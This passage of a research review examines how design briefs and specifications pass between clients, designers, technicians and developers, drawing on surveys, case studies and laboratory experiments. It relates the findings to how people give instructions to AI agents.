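These pressures make the number of questions designers ask a poor standard for AI agents. A designer may skip a useful question because the client isn't paying for it yet, which is no reason for an agent to skip it.

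### Clients who are ready, and what designers do about the rest

The consultants said that briefing depended heavily on how ready the client was to work with designers. Park-Lee and Person divide this readiness into four parts:

- experience of hiring designers before, without which clients tend to underestimate the time and money a project needs;
- knowledge of what design involves, which helps the client see what information the designer will want;
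- attitude, chiefly whether the client regards design as an investment or as an extra expense;
- stewardship, meaning that somebody in the company supervises design work, can say what it needs and can get the other departments to cooperate.

Small companies and entrepreneurs were often the hardest clients to develop a brief with. Large companies were not always easier. Their departments might not talk to each other or might be fighting for power, and an in-house designer with a very strong vision could leave the consultant little freedom. These are the consultants' opinions, and their clients might describe the same meetings differently. A person who has never used an AI agent probably has similar gaps in experience and knowledge, and will not know which details the agent needs.

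Most consultants adapted to unready clients by tailoring the conversation to them. They looked up the client's business before the first meeting, avoided jargon, showed sketches from earlier projects and explained the design process step by step. Many thought it essential to meet face to face, where they could interpret what the client said and draw possible versions of the problem by hand. Park-Lee and Person suspect that consultants did all this mainly to make the sale, though it also brought out information.

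Some consultants used checklists or workshops. The checklists covered the project's background, intended use, technical parts, manufacturing, marketing and project management. Consultants valued them most for uncertain projects, where they reduced the number of assumptions. Other consultants complained that a long checklist doesn't fit into a short first meeting. A workshop could bring several departments together to write what one consultant called a "collective brief". One consultant ran workshops at the first meetings with large, experienced clients. Another, who worked mainly with start-ups and small firms, held them only after the client had commissioned the project, to decide what was achievable with very little money.

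A few designers sold the early stage of design as a separate product. One package, which Park-Lee and Person call Starter, offered a few design ideas or renderings for a few thousand euros, so that a nervous client could try design without committing to a full project. One designer thought the results were sometimes superficial. In the other package, called Stint, consultants and the client's staff spent a short, intensive period observing users and building prototypes together before anyone had to specify a full development project. Stint addresses the incentive problem directly because the client pays the consultants to help find out what the brief should be.

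Tiller Design in Sydney proposed something similar when the University of Queensland invited bids to turn its research on microwave brain imaging into a medical product. The university's original request left open who would use the product and how. According to Visser, Tiller argued that nobody could write a useful brief until somebody had asked hospitals, doctors and paramedics what they needed. The project led to a device for diagnosing strokes, but this doesn't prove that the early phase made the difference, since there was no second team that skipped it.

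Even careful, paid work at the start of a project will miss requirements that appear later. In Prague, Anna Marešová was designing an open-sided tourist tram when, partway through construction, it was decided that the tram also had to run in winter. Thomson (2011), in *A Pilot Study of Client Complexity, Emergent Requirements and Stakeholder Perceptions*, studied how requirements that emerge during public-sector construction projects affect whether the people involved consider the projects successful. Park-Lee and Person also cite Haug's (2015) framework for drawing out and managing clients' requirements, but their own interviews suggest that such advice is hard to follow under a fixed price. Visser calls briefs dynamic documents, while the Finnish consultants describe a rigid plan. Both descriptions can be true of one project if its requirements change but its budget doesn't.

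### How marketers and agencies rate briefs

The clients' side is better represented in advertising, where marketers write briefs for creative agencies. Two Australian strategists, Matt Davies and Pieter-Paul von Weiler, founded the BetterBriefs Project and surveyed both groups with the research firm Flood + Partners. They presented the results in 2021 at an event of the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising (IPA), a British industry body. According to Campaign Canada, the sample was 944 marketers and 786 people working in agencies. The percentages in the table come from the IPA's *One third of marketing budgets could be wasted* (2021).

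| Opinion | Marketers who agreed | Agency staff who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Marketers write good briefs | 80% | 10% |
| The briefs give clear strategic direction | 78% | 5% |
| The briefs use clear and concise language | 83% | 7% |
| Good creative work is difficult without a good brief | 89% | 86% |
| The brief is among the most valuable and most neglected tools | 90% | 92% |
| Clients issue revised briefs too often | 69% | 73% |

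The 70-point gap in the first row does not measure how bad the briefs are. Marketers judged their own work, while agency staff judged what they receive from many clients, and nothing in the published results suggests that the two groups rated the same documents. An agency employee who thinks four in ten briefs are good could reasonably deny that marketers write good briefs.

The marketers' answers suggest that many of them see a problem in the industry but not in their own work. If 80% think they write good briefs and 90% think the industry neglects the brief, at least 70% must think both. The agencies may still be wrong, since they have reasons to blame the brief when a campaign fails.

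The organisers also had an interest in the result. Novosedlik, in *Marketers think they write good briefs. Agencies disagree*, describes BetterBriefs as a business that sells advice and training on briefs. The founders promoted the survey in the trade press, including The Drum (2021), and Mi3 reports that Mark Ritson, a well-known marketing teacher, helped recruit respondents in return for access to the results. People who were already annoyed about briefs may have been more likely to answer. The most quoted figure, that poor briefs and misdirected work waste 33% of marketing budgets, is an average of respondents' guesses, not a calculation from financial accounts.

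The disagreement has been stable. A 2025 BetterBriefs survey had 1,034 respondents in 54 countries, and Marketing-Interactive's *79% marketers feel good about writing briefs, only 6% of agencies agree* (2025) gives nearly the same gap in its title as the earlier survey found. The same organisers ran both surveys, so the second is not an independent check.

If clients are usually confident in their briefs, asking them whether a brief is clear will not reveal much, because they will usually say yes. An agency would learn more by asking the marketer which of two audiences matters more, or by describing the campaign it would make from the brief and letting the marketer object.

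## Case studies: briefs and specifications followed through the handoff

A case study examines particular documents, unlike the BetterBriefs survey. Researchers read the brief or specification and talk to people who wrote it or worked from it. They can sometimes trace a misunderstanding to a single page.

### A lamp and a loudspeaker

In *Decoding design briefs*, Busch, Jensen and Barros (2023) studied two Danish companies. Company A sells furniture, lighting and accessories, and writes briefs for the outside designers it hires. Consultancy B is a small team of senior product designers who receive briefs from clients. The researchers read five briefs from each company, picked a typical one from each, and held an hour-long interview about it. Company A's was for a lamp, and they interviewed the design manager who wrote it. Consultancy B's came from a client who wanted a loudspeaker, and they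 interviewed the consultancy's founder, who had worked on the project.

The researchers sorted the content of both briefs by topic into strategy, context, and performance (the requirements the product has to meet). They also recorded whether each item was text or an image, and graded it on four levels of abstraction. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Meaning | Possible example for a lamp |
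|---|---|---|
| Very abstract | Far from the product, and needs a lot of interpretation | A photograph of fog over a harbour |
| Abstract | From a related field, and needs some interpretation | A photograph of an elegant chair |
| Specific | Makes the range of solutions clear without giving a figure | "A simple shade in spun aluminium" |
| Very specific | States a requirement that somebody can measure | "30 centimetres across" |

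Performance was the largest topic in both briefs, making up 40% of the lamp brief and 55% of the loudspeaker brief. Busch and colleagues suggest that the loudspeaker client could say less about its strategy and values because Consultancy B already knew them. The clients differed in which subjects they treated as open, and that difference, rather than the percentages, explains why one brief caused trouble.

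Before writing its brief, Company A had decided that it wanted a simple lamp in spun aluminium, with a particular light source, that would be a "cousin" to a product it already sold. The brief was precise about all this and included a page of pictures showing four simple spun lamps. But the company hired outside designers to get a "new perspective", which the brief described abstractly in both words and pictures. The design manager said that a new perspective might be what justifies adding another pendant lamp to a market with thousands of them. Designers could therefore tell where to follow the client and where to invent. Showing them four similar lamps might cause design fixation, the tendency to copy features of an example, but Company A wanted them to copy those features.

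The loudspeaker brief was specific about the sound, the controls and the position of the speakers. The client was expert in these areas, and the designers took those requirements seriously. For the appearance, which the client knew less about, the brief had a mood board, a collage of pictures meant to convey a look. The pictures all came from outside the field of loudspeakers and suggested a wild mixture of styles. The client's production methods and its approach to its markets ruled out much of what the board seemed to allow. The founder said of the client, "The way they give us freedom, it is not actually there". The designers rarely looked at the board and relied on what they had learned about the client over the years. They did develop some concepts from it, but the client quickly rejected them, as the designers had expected.

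Vague guidance can therefore be worse than none when the client will accept only certain options. If the brief had included nothing about appearance, the designers would have relied on their knowledge of the client, as they mostly did anyway. Suppose that knowledge leads them to an acceptable style eight times out of ten. If the board shows five styles and the client will accept only one, designers who trust the board and pick from it at random will succeed two times out of ten. Consultancy B knew enough to ignore the board, but a new consultancy, or an AI agent with only the brief, would have had little reason to. Researchers have since found that vague wording misleads AI agents more than deleting the information does.

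Unlike Company A, the loudspeaker client was not willing to accept a wide range of answers to its vague request. Vagueness alone was not the problem, since Company A's "new perspective" was at least as vague as the mood board.

The evidence that the lamp brief worked is weaker than the evidence that the loudspeaker brief failed. Busch and colleagues did not interview a designer who had used the lamp brief, and they infer that it saved work but did not measure this. They also heard only the designer's side of the loudspeaker project, and the client might say the consultancy lacked ambition. The favourable account comes from someone who wrote a brief and the unfavourable one from someone who received one, and opinions in the advertising survey divided the same way. Busch and colleagues also left out the meetings in which clients and designers clarify briefs.

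Some laboratory research suggests that abstract examples protect designers from fixation. The mood board may have done so, but it also gave the designers no usable direction. Two cases are enough to cast doubt on a general rule, but they cannot show how often a mood board fails to give direction, or whether a more specific one would have led to a better loudspeaker.

### Detailed briefs that get little response

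How much detail is useful also depends on what the brief is for. Read and Bohemia found several functions in the design literature: a brief can settle a project's scope for everyone involved, give each team a plan with definite deliverables, provide a rough direction that inspires new ideas, or supply the criteria for judging the result. A company updating an existing product may want to rule out deviation from the plan, while one hoping for a breakthrough may welcome several interpretations. One design writer suggests that a comprehensive brief may even have been the most important factor in reviving General Motors' Cadillac brand, but Read and Bohemia consider such an effect extremely hard to measure.

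In one case study, nearly 250 design students in Japan, Korea, Australia, China, Taiwan, England and Canada worked in small teams on the theme of gift-giving. Each team wrote a brief proposing a gift for a partner team abroad, which played the client and sent comments online. Some teams worked hard to remove ambiguous or colloquial language. This reduced confusion, but some of them got generic comments back. One student said of the partner team that "they liked everything and said just go ahead".

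Read and Bohemia think these briefs had become too specific to prompt any ideas. Some teams had chosen a design early and written it into the brief, so their partners could do little except approve or criticise it. When useful suggestions did arrive, one student felt it was too late to use them. Unlike Company A, which wanted to settle most questions about its lamp, the students needed their partners to raise some.

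Other explanations are possible. Many of the partners were reading in a foreign language and asked for pictures, and most of the teams that received detailed comments had used more images, though a few well-written briefs with no images also did well. Read and Bohemia cannot separate the effects of too much detail and too few pictures, because they reviewed only a selection of the teams and did not vary one feature at a time. Still, the students' experience is a reason to be careful about treating approval as evidence of agreement. If an AI agent writes a long specification and the user replies "looks fine", the user may have agreed with every line or may have found nothing to say.

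### From knitwear designer to technician

A second handoff often follows the client's brief, when the designer gives somebody else a specification for making the product. This time the designer's intentions can get lost. In knitwear companies, a designer decides how a garment should look, and a technician programs an industrial machine to knit it.

*CAD Systems and the Division of Labour in Knitwear Design* (1994) describes this work in Britain. It draws on interviews with designers and technicians, mostly about large companies, and on questionnaires from senior designers at about 20 of the roughly 75 companies the researchers could identify. Designers usually modify an existing garment, then pass on the result as a sketch, a knitted sample, or a description of how the new garment differs from another one. The technician's most complex programs can take two weeks to write, and they have to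 run fast because knitting time is a large part of a garment's cost.

Information gets lost in both directions. *Knitwear Customisation as Repeated Redesign* (Eckert and Stacey, 2003) describes designers' specifications as often vague, incomplete, inconsistent and inaccurate. Designers have little training on the machines and often request stitch patterns that a machine cannot knit, or cannot knit cheaply. Designers and technicians usually compromise, but technicians who are short of time sometimes make major changes without consulting the designer. Experienced people in the trade also told the researchers that some technicians call a design impossible because they don't want to program it.

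Some problems appear only when someone combines two clear instructions. In an example from Eckert and Stacey, a sweater has a repeating pattern of small swans. The specification gives the size of a swan and the width of the garment, but a whole number of evenly spaced swans does not fit. Somebody has to cut off part of a swan, change the spacing, change the width or redraw the swan. Each option changes how the sweater looks, and nobody can tell from the specification which one the designer would mind least. If the pattern is made of cables, in which columns of stitches cross over each other, cutting through a crossing makes the fabric unravel.

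More detailed specifications are not an easy remedy. Eckert and Stacey say that an accurate specification on paper takes a long time to write and may not be worth the effort. Designers also have trouble learning to write better ones because they get little feedback beyond the finished sample. If a sleeve looks wrong, the designer cannot tell whether her measurements were bad or the technician altered them to suit the yarn. A person who looks only at an AI agent's finished work has the same difficulty deciding whether to rewrite the instruction.

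Eckert developed a prototype program to give designers faster feedback. The designer picks a type of body, neck and sleeve and enters whatever measurements she has. The program fills in the rest from standard values and draws the garment, so she can see the result of a missing or inconsistent measurement before a technician starts work. This takes less than a minute. Designers responded well in informal evaluations, but Eckert and Stacey only predict that the program will reduce the number of samples. *The technical designer* (2015), a thesis that revisits Eckert's findings through interviews with designers and technicians, explores a more radical approach, which is to remove the handoff by having the designer program and knit seamless garments herself.

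### What a reader may change

People outside knitwear also commonly describe a design by comparing it with an earlier one. Eckert, Stacey and Earl (2003), in *Ambiguity is a Double-Edged Sword*, observed this in meetings at several large engineering companies. An engineer might propose using the cylinder head arrangement of the new four-cylinder engine on a six-cylinder one, which conveys a great deal in a few words to a colleague who knows the first engine. But the engineer may mean only the position of the cylinder head, while the colleague assumes that the fuel injection system is included. The fuller calendar instruction in Anthropic's guide, which tells the agent to follow the pattern of an existing widget, has the same weakness. The agent has to decide whether the pattern includes the colours, the error messages and any poor practices in the old code.

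Many design researchers value ambiguity because people can see new possibilities in a rough sketch. Eckert and colleagues accept that this can help people who are designing together, since they usually find out quickly whether they have understood each other. In a handoff, the reader works alone and may build on a wrong interpretation for days. The reader needs to know which unstated features are fixed and which are free, and Eckert and colleagues consider this as important as the explicit content.

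In *Against Ambiguity*, Stacey and Eckert (2003) conclude that designers should share uncertain ideas but be as clear as possible about what is uncertain. They recommend a systematic notation for marking provisional parts. Drawings can mislead because viewers often can't tell whether a sketch is rough on purpose or just badly drawn, and they may take a polished drawing for a final decision. The head of new product development at one British engineering company stopped using sketches with outsiders for this reason. His company sends them computer drawings in which simplified parts of the old design stand in for some of the new ones.

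By this standard, the loudspeaker client could have kept its mood board and added a note listing the materials and shapes its factory could produce. A user asking an AI agent for a calendar could likewise add "choose any layout, but keep our colours".

### From designer to software developer

In software, designers decide how an application should look and respond, and developers write the code. For *Design Breakdowns* (2017), Maudet and colleagues interviewed 16 people, observed two meetings between designers and developers, and ran a design session with two designer-developer pairs. The interviews pointed to three recurring problems: designers omitted critical details, ignored edge cases (unusual situations that the software still has to handle), or disregarded technical limitations. These problems caused unnecessary rework and differences between the design and the finished product.

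A calendar widget could have all three problems. Suppose a designer draws one month with five rows of dates. The drawing doesn't show what happens when somebody clicks on a date. The designer may never have thought about months that need six rows, such as a 31-day month that begins on a Saturday when weeks start on Sunday. The designer may also want the months to slide smoothly from one to the next, which the project's code library may not support because it can only replace one month with another.

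A developer who asks about the click will probably get an immediate answer, because the designer has likely imagined it. The designer may not have considered the sixth row until the developer asks, so the developer needs a decision and not just information. With the sliding months, the developer has the missing fact that the designer needs before choosing.

In the design session, both pairs struggled to describe interactions, even ones that already existed. To produce a complete description, they had to work from individual examples towards rules. A drawing of one month is an example, while "use as many rows as the month needs" is a rule that covers every month. The example is easier to discuss, but the developer can't tell which of its features are accidental.

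The observed meetings suggest that involving the developer early reduces these problems, although new ones appeared as the project went on. Two meetings cannot show how large the benefit is. The follow-up, *Enact*, reports the same three problems and proposes principles for better tools, such as keeping a single source of truth. Its findings are so close to the earlier ones that the two probably overlap, so it adds little independent confirmation. In *Who is to Blame*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on collaboration between designers and developers, then examined online forums and the discussions in one open-source project to see how the problems show up in current practice. Such records do not depend on an interviewee's memory, but people may be more likely to write on a forum when something has gone wrong.

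### Four causes of failure

Most of the failures in these studies fall under four causes, and each calls for a different response from the executor.

| Cause | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Information omitted | The drawing of a calendar does not show what a click does | Look it up, or ask |
| Information misread | An engineer assumes that "the same arrangement" includes the fuel injection | State the interpretation before starting work |
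| Instruction contradicted by other evidence | The mood board suggests styles that the client's factory cannot make | Describe the conflict and ask which side should give way |
| Design changed later | A technician alters a garment to save knitting time | Report the change and the reason for it |

One failure can have several causes. A technician who gets a sleeve wrong may have lacked a measurement, filled it in from a similar garment, and then changed the shape to suit the machine. Nobody can separate these steps by looking only at the finished sweater. Counting failures by cause would therefore require records made during the project, which interviews rarely provide.

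Someone who knows the trade can often spot an omission in a brief, because a developer, for example, has to write something for every click. A misreading is harder to catch. An engineer who wrongly thinks an instruction covers the fuel injection believes the instruction is complete and has no reason to ask. People can also misread how strictly a message binds them. *Formality in design communication* (Eckert, Stacey and Earl, 2013) draws on cases from knitwear, mechanical engineering and other fields, and finds that different understandings of formality can cause misunderstandings between specialists and between designers and clients. For example, a client may offer a price as a rough guide while the designer treats it as a limit.

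Whoever carries out a brief can notice that it conflicts with another fact only if they know that fact. Consultancy B had years of experience with its client, and a knitting technician knows what the machine can do. An AI agent can find a technical conflict by running the code, but it can learn that a client always rejects bright colours only if somebody has recorded this where the agent can read it.

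Changes during the work are the hardest to prevent with a better brief, because the technician often learns that a pattern is too slow only after trying to program it. If the technician reports what changed and why, the designer can object in time and learn which parts of the next specification need more care.

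## Laboratory studies of designers and of what the brief contains

In a laboratory, researchers can give several designers the same task and record their decisions as they happen. In some studies, everyone gets the same brief, and the researchers observe what the designers ask for. In others, each group gets a different brief, and judges compare the designs.

### Nine designers and a litter bin

In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) gave nine industrial designers two and a half hours each to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. The designers all worked in consultancies and had at least five years' experience. They thought aloud as they worked. The written brief outlined the problem and introduced the parties involved. An experimenter sat nearby with the rest of the information on separate sheets, including interviews with the client, a survey of passengers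 and facts about materials. Designers received a sheet only if they asked about its subject. The sheets were about as vague and inconsistent as real sources usually are.

The designers treated the brief as open to change. In the 26th minute, one of them thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the train floor, and asked whether that was outside the assignment. He then realised that the train's toilets were already a disposal system of this kind. He asked about them, was shocked to learn that they emptied straight onto the track, and decided to change that too. He began designing a container that would suck in and compress all the litter, and asked to discuss his interpretation with the railway company. The judges rated his concept the most creative of the nine.

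Another designer noticed that the client wanted a "system", and took this to include getting the litter off the train. He later narrowed the task by keeping the existing method of emptying the bins, and dropped an idea for combining the bin with a seat because he was short of time. His concept got the highest overall score. The judges evidently accepted the smaller task, but a client who had chosen the word "system" deliberately might not have.

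### How problem and solution develop together

Dorst and Cross describe this behaviour as co-evolution, using a model by Maher and colleagues. Their main example concerns newspapers.

1. The designer explores the problem by asking for information. Different sheets mention that newspapers make up 40% of the bins' contents, that passengers leave them on luggage racks, that cleaners dislike collecting them, and that the railway is thinking about recycling.
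2. The designer connects these scattered facts. The problem now has a partial structure, because a large part of the litter is a single material that causes trouble of its own.
3. That structure suggests part of a solution, which is to keep newspapers out of the bins.
4. The designer develops the idea into a form, such as a rack attached to each bin or a collection point at the end of a compartment.
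5. The idea changes the problem, which is now about two kinds of waste. The designer checks whether earlier ideas still fit, alters them, and continues until the problem and the solution match.

All nine designers had the newspaper idea and thought it was original. So did the 21 students who worked on the same assignment in earlier studies by Christiaans. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hands over a task, since people who collect the same facts may reach the same view of the problem without discussing it. But the facts in this assignment suggested the idea unusually clearly, and the designers still disagreed about whether to redesign a bin, a compartment or a whole train.

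The designer's question about toilets supports Rittel and Webber's argument that the solution determines which facts matter. A client would be unlikely to mention toilets in a brief about litter bins, and the designer had no reason to ask about them until he imagined a hole in the floor.

The experienced designers also worked through a fairly standard set of questions, such as what the company could manufacture and how much it could invest, and seemed to expect certain answers. Dorst and Cross call these expectations a default project. The designers set aside the sheets that surprised them to use as the basis for their ideas. The students in the earlier studies tried to absorb all the information before organising it. Kikuchi and Ogawa's graphic designers used past projects to fill the gaps in a request, whereas the Dutch designers made a similar comparison to find out how the new project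 differed.

A study of nine people working on one assignment can show that co-evolution happens, but not how common it is. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that it occurred regularly in a professional team's work and that the team leader often initiated it. *The Evolution of "Co-evolution" (Part I)*, a critical review, finds that researchers use the term for several concepts, so two studies that report co-evolution may have observed different things.

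### Whether experts ask for more

The evidence on whether experts ask more questions is mixed, partly because researchers have counted different things. Experts might ask more because they know what can go wrong.

*Design Cognition* (Cross, 2001), a review of research on how designers think, describes a study of junior and senior industrial design students by Christiaans and Dorst (1992). The juniors gathered little information and solved a simple version of the problem, unaware of many of its difficulties. The seniors fell into two groups. The group with the more creative results asked for less information, used it immediately and set priorities early. The other group gathered a great deal of information, and some of them collected data instead of designing anything.

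In a 1999 experiment by Atman and her colleagues, 26 engineering students entering university and 24 about to graduate had about three hours to design a playground for a corner lot. According to the brief, they could ask an administrator for anything else they needed, such as a site plan. In *The Design Processes of Engineering Educators*, Atman, Turns and colleagues later gave the task to four university teachers of engineering and compared their results with the students' averages.

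| Average per person | Entering students | Graduating students | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items of information gathered | 14.2 | 25.0 | 35.3 |
| Items the person requested | 11.4 | 15.8 | 17.3 |
| Items the person assumed | 2.8 | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Constraints in the brief that the design met, out of seven | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Quality score | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

The graduating students gathered about 11 more items of information than the entering students, but roughly 60% of the difference was assumptions. For example, the researchers counted it as an item when one of the teachers assumed that adults would be around to supervise the children. The graduating students made about two-fifths more requests than the entering students and more than three times as many assumptions. So the more advanced students did ask more, but mainly they noticed more things that the design depended on and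 supplied many of the answers themselves. The extra information did not help them keep to the brief, since both groups broke about two of its seven constraints.

The teachers' average is misleading because two of them made 31 and 38 requests and the other two obtained nothing by asking. One of those two had worked on neighbourhood playgrounds and relied on his experience. The other asked one early question, about something the administrator did not have, and then seems to have decided that most information was unavailable. The two who made many requests scored 0.54 and 0.51 for quality, and the other two scored 0.36 and 0.31. The difference may come from asking, or from the low scorers' choice to stop before working out the details, since the score rewarded detailed specifications. A sample of four is too small to separate the two explanations.

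A larger study, *Engineering design processes* (Atman, Adams and colleagues, 2007), compared 19 expert engineers with the same 50 students. The experts spent significantly more time on the task, including more time working out what the problem was. They also gathered significantly more information, in more categories, and Atman and colleagues conclude that this is a major difference between students and advanced engineers.

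The 2007 study and Christiaans and Dorst disagree less than they appear to. Christiaans and Dorst's finding is about which senior students did well, while the 2007 study compares experts with students. The tasks also rewarded different behaviour. In the 2007 study, someone had to be able to build the playground from the designer's plans without asking questions, so the designer needed prices and dimensions. The industrial design students needed a creative concept, which they could produce without most of that information. If the 2007 study counted information the way the earlier studies did, some of what it recorded as gathered by experts was their own assumptions.

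Knowing how to use an answer seems to matter as much as getting it. According to Cross, first-year engineering students who spent a large share of their time defining the problem did not produce good designs, but seniors who paid more attention to the problem tended to produce better ones. He also reports research by Lloyd and Scott in which engineers with experience of a particular type of problem tended to start from a proposed solution rather than from analysis. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of expertise. An expert may ask many questions about an unfamiliar playground and very few about the tenth, though asking few works less well the more the tenth differs from the other nine.

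Asking questions was also much easier in these laboratories than in a consultancy, because designers got answers immediately and had no commission to lose.

### Fixation on an example

Clients often put an example in a brief to make their wishes clearer. In the best-known experiment on the effect of such examples, Jansson and Smith (1991) gave senior students and professional mechanical engineers a short written brief, and some of them also received a picture of an existing solution. According to Cross, those who had seen the picture produced designs with many more of its features than those who had not, an effect researchers call design fixation.

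Purcell and Gero followed this up in a series of experiments with senior students. Mechanical engineering students copied the features of a routine example, but when the example was innovative, they used its underlying principle to make new designs. Industrial design students produced a wide variety of designs in both cases. Purcell and Gero suggest that industrial designers are "fixated on being different", perhaps because their teachers encourage variety.

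Which response is better depends on why the client included the example. Purcell and Gero's engineers would have suited Company A, the Danish firm that wanted its new lamp to resemble the four in its brief. A client who includes an example to show what competitors already sell would prefer the industrial designers. Both briefs could contain the same picture, so a sentence explaining why it is there may help more than a second picture.

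Designers can also become attached to their own first idea. Cross cites Ullman and colleagues, who found that experienced mechanical engineers usually pursued a single proposal and patched it when serious problems appeared. If designers base that first idea on a wrong guess about what the client wants, they may keep it despite a good deal of contrary evidence. An experiment by Smith and Tjandra suggests that starting again helps. Nine groups of four students played a design game, and the three best designs came from groups that had scrapped their first attempt. But the game involved arranging coloured triangles, which is unlike ordinary design work.

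A vague brief may make this attachment more likely. Fricke gave engineers either a precise or an imprecise version of the same task, and those with the imprecise version tended to produce fewer alternatives. Cross's explanation is that designers with an imprecise brief have to frame the problem themselves, and their framing leads them quickly to a solution they prefer. If he is right, a client who wants several different ideas would do better to ask for them than to leave the brief open.

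### Three versions of the mobility brief

Georgios Koronis and his colleagues ran most of the experiments that vary a brief, many of them with students at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. One of these experiments, from 2020, used the mobility brief, which asked for a device to help people with low incomes and physical disabilities. Koronis and colleagues divided 65 first-year students by class into three groups and gave each group 15 minutes to sketch.

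The control group received the plain brief. A second group received the same needs with a list of abstract restatements. For example, easy repair also appeared as "restoring something to its original state". The third group handled physical examples of existing solutions before reading the plain brief. The students produced 192 sketches, which judges rated from 1 to 5 for novelty and usefulness. Novelty was how much the device differed from the usual ways of getting about. Usefulness was the average of two ratings, one for how much the device would improve the user's mobility and one for whether industry could make it with today's technology.

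The researchers used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the sketches by score and compares the groups' average ranks. For novelty, the test statistic, H, was 32.89. With three groups, H would exceed 6 only about one time in twenty if the brief made no difference. Students who had handled the examples scored lower on novelty than both other groups, and the abstract group did not differ significantly from the control group. The differences in usefulness were not statistically significant (p = .120). These figures imply that the version of the brief accounts for about 18% of the variation in the novelty rankings and about 2% in the usefulness rankings.

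Those percentages are less reliable than they look. Each version went to only one class, so if one class happened to be more inventive, its brief would look better. The test also treats every sketch as independent, although each student drew up to three. Koronis and colleagues say in their discussion that physical examples favoured useful ideas, but their test doesn't support this. The evidence that examples reduced novelty is much stronger, and it agrees with Jansson and Smith's findings.

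### Numbers, a video and an orange squeezer

An earlier experiment relates more closely to the usual advice to be specific. In *The Impact of Design Briefs on Creativity*, Koronis, Silva and Kang (2018) asked 181 first-year students to design a device for extracting orange juice at home. In the plain brief, the device had to be low in cost, easy to manufacture, machine washable and small. A numerical version replaced these requirements with a target cost of $20, no more than two manufacturing processes, no significant damage after 100 washes, and a volume that fits inside a 15-centimetre cube. Some classes also watched a video of someone using an ordinary squeezer, and some received a real squeezer to handle.

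In this factorial experiment, eight classes each received a different brief, which together covered every combination of the three additions. Students worked in teams, passing their drawings round so that members could add to each other's ideas, and produced 522 drawings. Three judges scored the drawings from 1 to 5 for novelty, appropriateness (how well the design followed the brief) and usability (how much juice it would extract with how little effort). For each addition, the table gives the average score of the four briefs that had it minus the average of the four that did not. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

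| Addition to the brief | Novelty | Appropriateness | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical requirements | −0.20* | +0.08 | +0.04 |
| Video of a squeezer in use | −0.16* | +0.33* | +0.18* |
| Real squeezer | −0.25* | +0.01 | −0.05 |

All three additions made the designs less novel, but only the video made them fit the brief better. Numbers alone had little effect. Designs from the brief with both numbers and video scored highest on appropriateness (3.13, against 2.58 for the plain brief) and usability, while those from the brief with numbers and a real squeezer scored lowest on appropriateness. Koronis and colleagues conclude that numerical data improves both measures, which is true of numbers combined with video but not of numbers in general.

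One possible reason is that the numbers made the test harder. Almost any kitchen gadget has a "small footprint", but many do not fit inside a 15-centimetre cube, so a judge who compared each sketch with its own brief would have had more to object to when the brief gave numbers. A judge also cannot tell from a sketch whether a squeezer would cost $20 or survive 100 washes. The exact figures might have helped more if the students had been building the squeezers.

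Students may also have paid little attention to the figures. *Design Briefs* (2023), a paper on design education, cites research by Demirbaş and Timur Öğüt which found that students often ignored the brief in practice. An experiment that compares two briefs measures the effect of handing them out, which is smaller than the effect of reading them if many students don't read them.

### Experience, reframing and conflicting results

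In *The Influence of Design Brief Information on Creative Outcomes*, Koronis, Casakin and colleagues (2021) returned to the mobility device with 109 first-year and final-year students. One version of the brief gave the requirements only in abstract language, so "affordable" became "acquiring within a person's resource capability". Another kept the plain wording and added a reframing exercise, in which students drew a fishbone diagram of a problem's possible causes, asked repeatedly why each problem occurred, and then rewrote the task as a question beginning "How might we". A third version combined the abstract wording with the exercise.

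The final-year students produced more novel designs than the first-years with all three briefs. Their designs were more useful only with the combined brief. With the other two, the first-years' designs were slightly but not significantly more useful. In both year groups, the brief with plain wording and reframing led to less novel designs than the combined brief did. Among first-years, it also led to more useful designs.

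This result is disappointing for reframing, which the designers in Paton and Dorst's interviews associated with innovative projects. However, the students reframed alone from a sheet of paper, while the interviewed designers did it in conversation with a client who could supply facts and object to bad ideas. No group received the plain brief without the exercise, so the experiment cannot show whether reframing reduced novelty or abstract wording increased it. Students who did the exercise also spent 40 minutes on it before sketching, which gave them far more time with the problem than the others had.

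Other experiments by the same researchers also found that examples reduced novelty, but many of their other results differed. *Impact of Design Briefs on Creative Outcomes* (Koronis, Silva and colleagues, 2018) found that a video lowered novelty. *Crafting briefs to stimulate creativity in the design studio* (Koronis, Casakin and Silva, 2021), a study of 158 novices, found, unlike the squeezer experiment, that numerical requirements helped students follow the brief and that physical examples made designs more usable, though the examples again reduced novelty. Students who had seen a visual prompt believed it was making their ideas more novel, but their scores showed that it made them less novel, so asking designers whether an example influenced them is unlikely to reveal fixation.

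Results for abstract wording are the least consistent. In the 2020 experiment, the abstract group ranked last for usefulness, though the difference was not significant. In *A study on the link between design brief structure and stimulus fidelity* (Koronis, Silva and colleagues, 2022), abstract briefs did well on usefulness, and the most novel designs came from students who received contextual information. Context is also a kind of detail, yet the other kinds had reduced novelty. In related work, Koronis and colleagues describe contextual information as facts about a product's importance and its health benefits. Such facts explain why people want the product without showing what it should look like, which may be why they do not cause fixation. *An Experimental Comparison of Analogy Representation Effects on Creative Outcomes* (Koronis, Casakin and Silva) has since compared visual and written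 analogies in briefs, using 135 undergraduates.

The safest conclusion is that showing designers an existing product makes their ideas less novel. The other effects vary with the task, the students and the measure. One group of researchers did all this work, mostly with beginners sketching for a few minutes, so even the consistent findings need testing on professionals working on real projects.

### What the judges scored

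None of these experiments measured whether a design matched what a client wanted but had not said. This is the main gap between laboratory research on briefs and the problem of communicating intent.

The Koronis experiments use a method developed by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, in which experts rate each piece of work independently and the researchers check that they broadly agree. Experts often do agree, as in Dorst and Cross's study, where five design teachers and practising designers judged the concepts. They saw each concept as a slide for 15 seconds at a time, and their overall scores had an agreement coefficient of 0.71, where 1 is perfect. In the squeezer experiment the coefficients were 0.66 for novelty, 0.69 for appropriateness and only 0.49 for usability, slightly below the level that Koronis and colleagues call acceptable.

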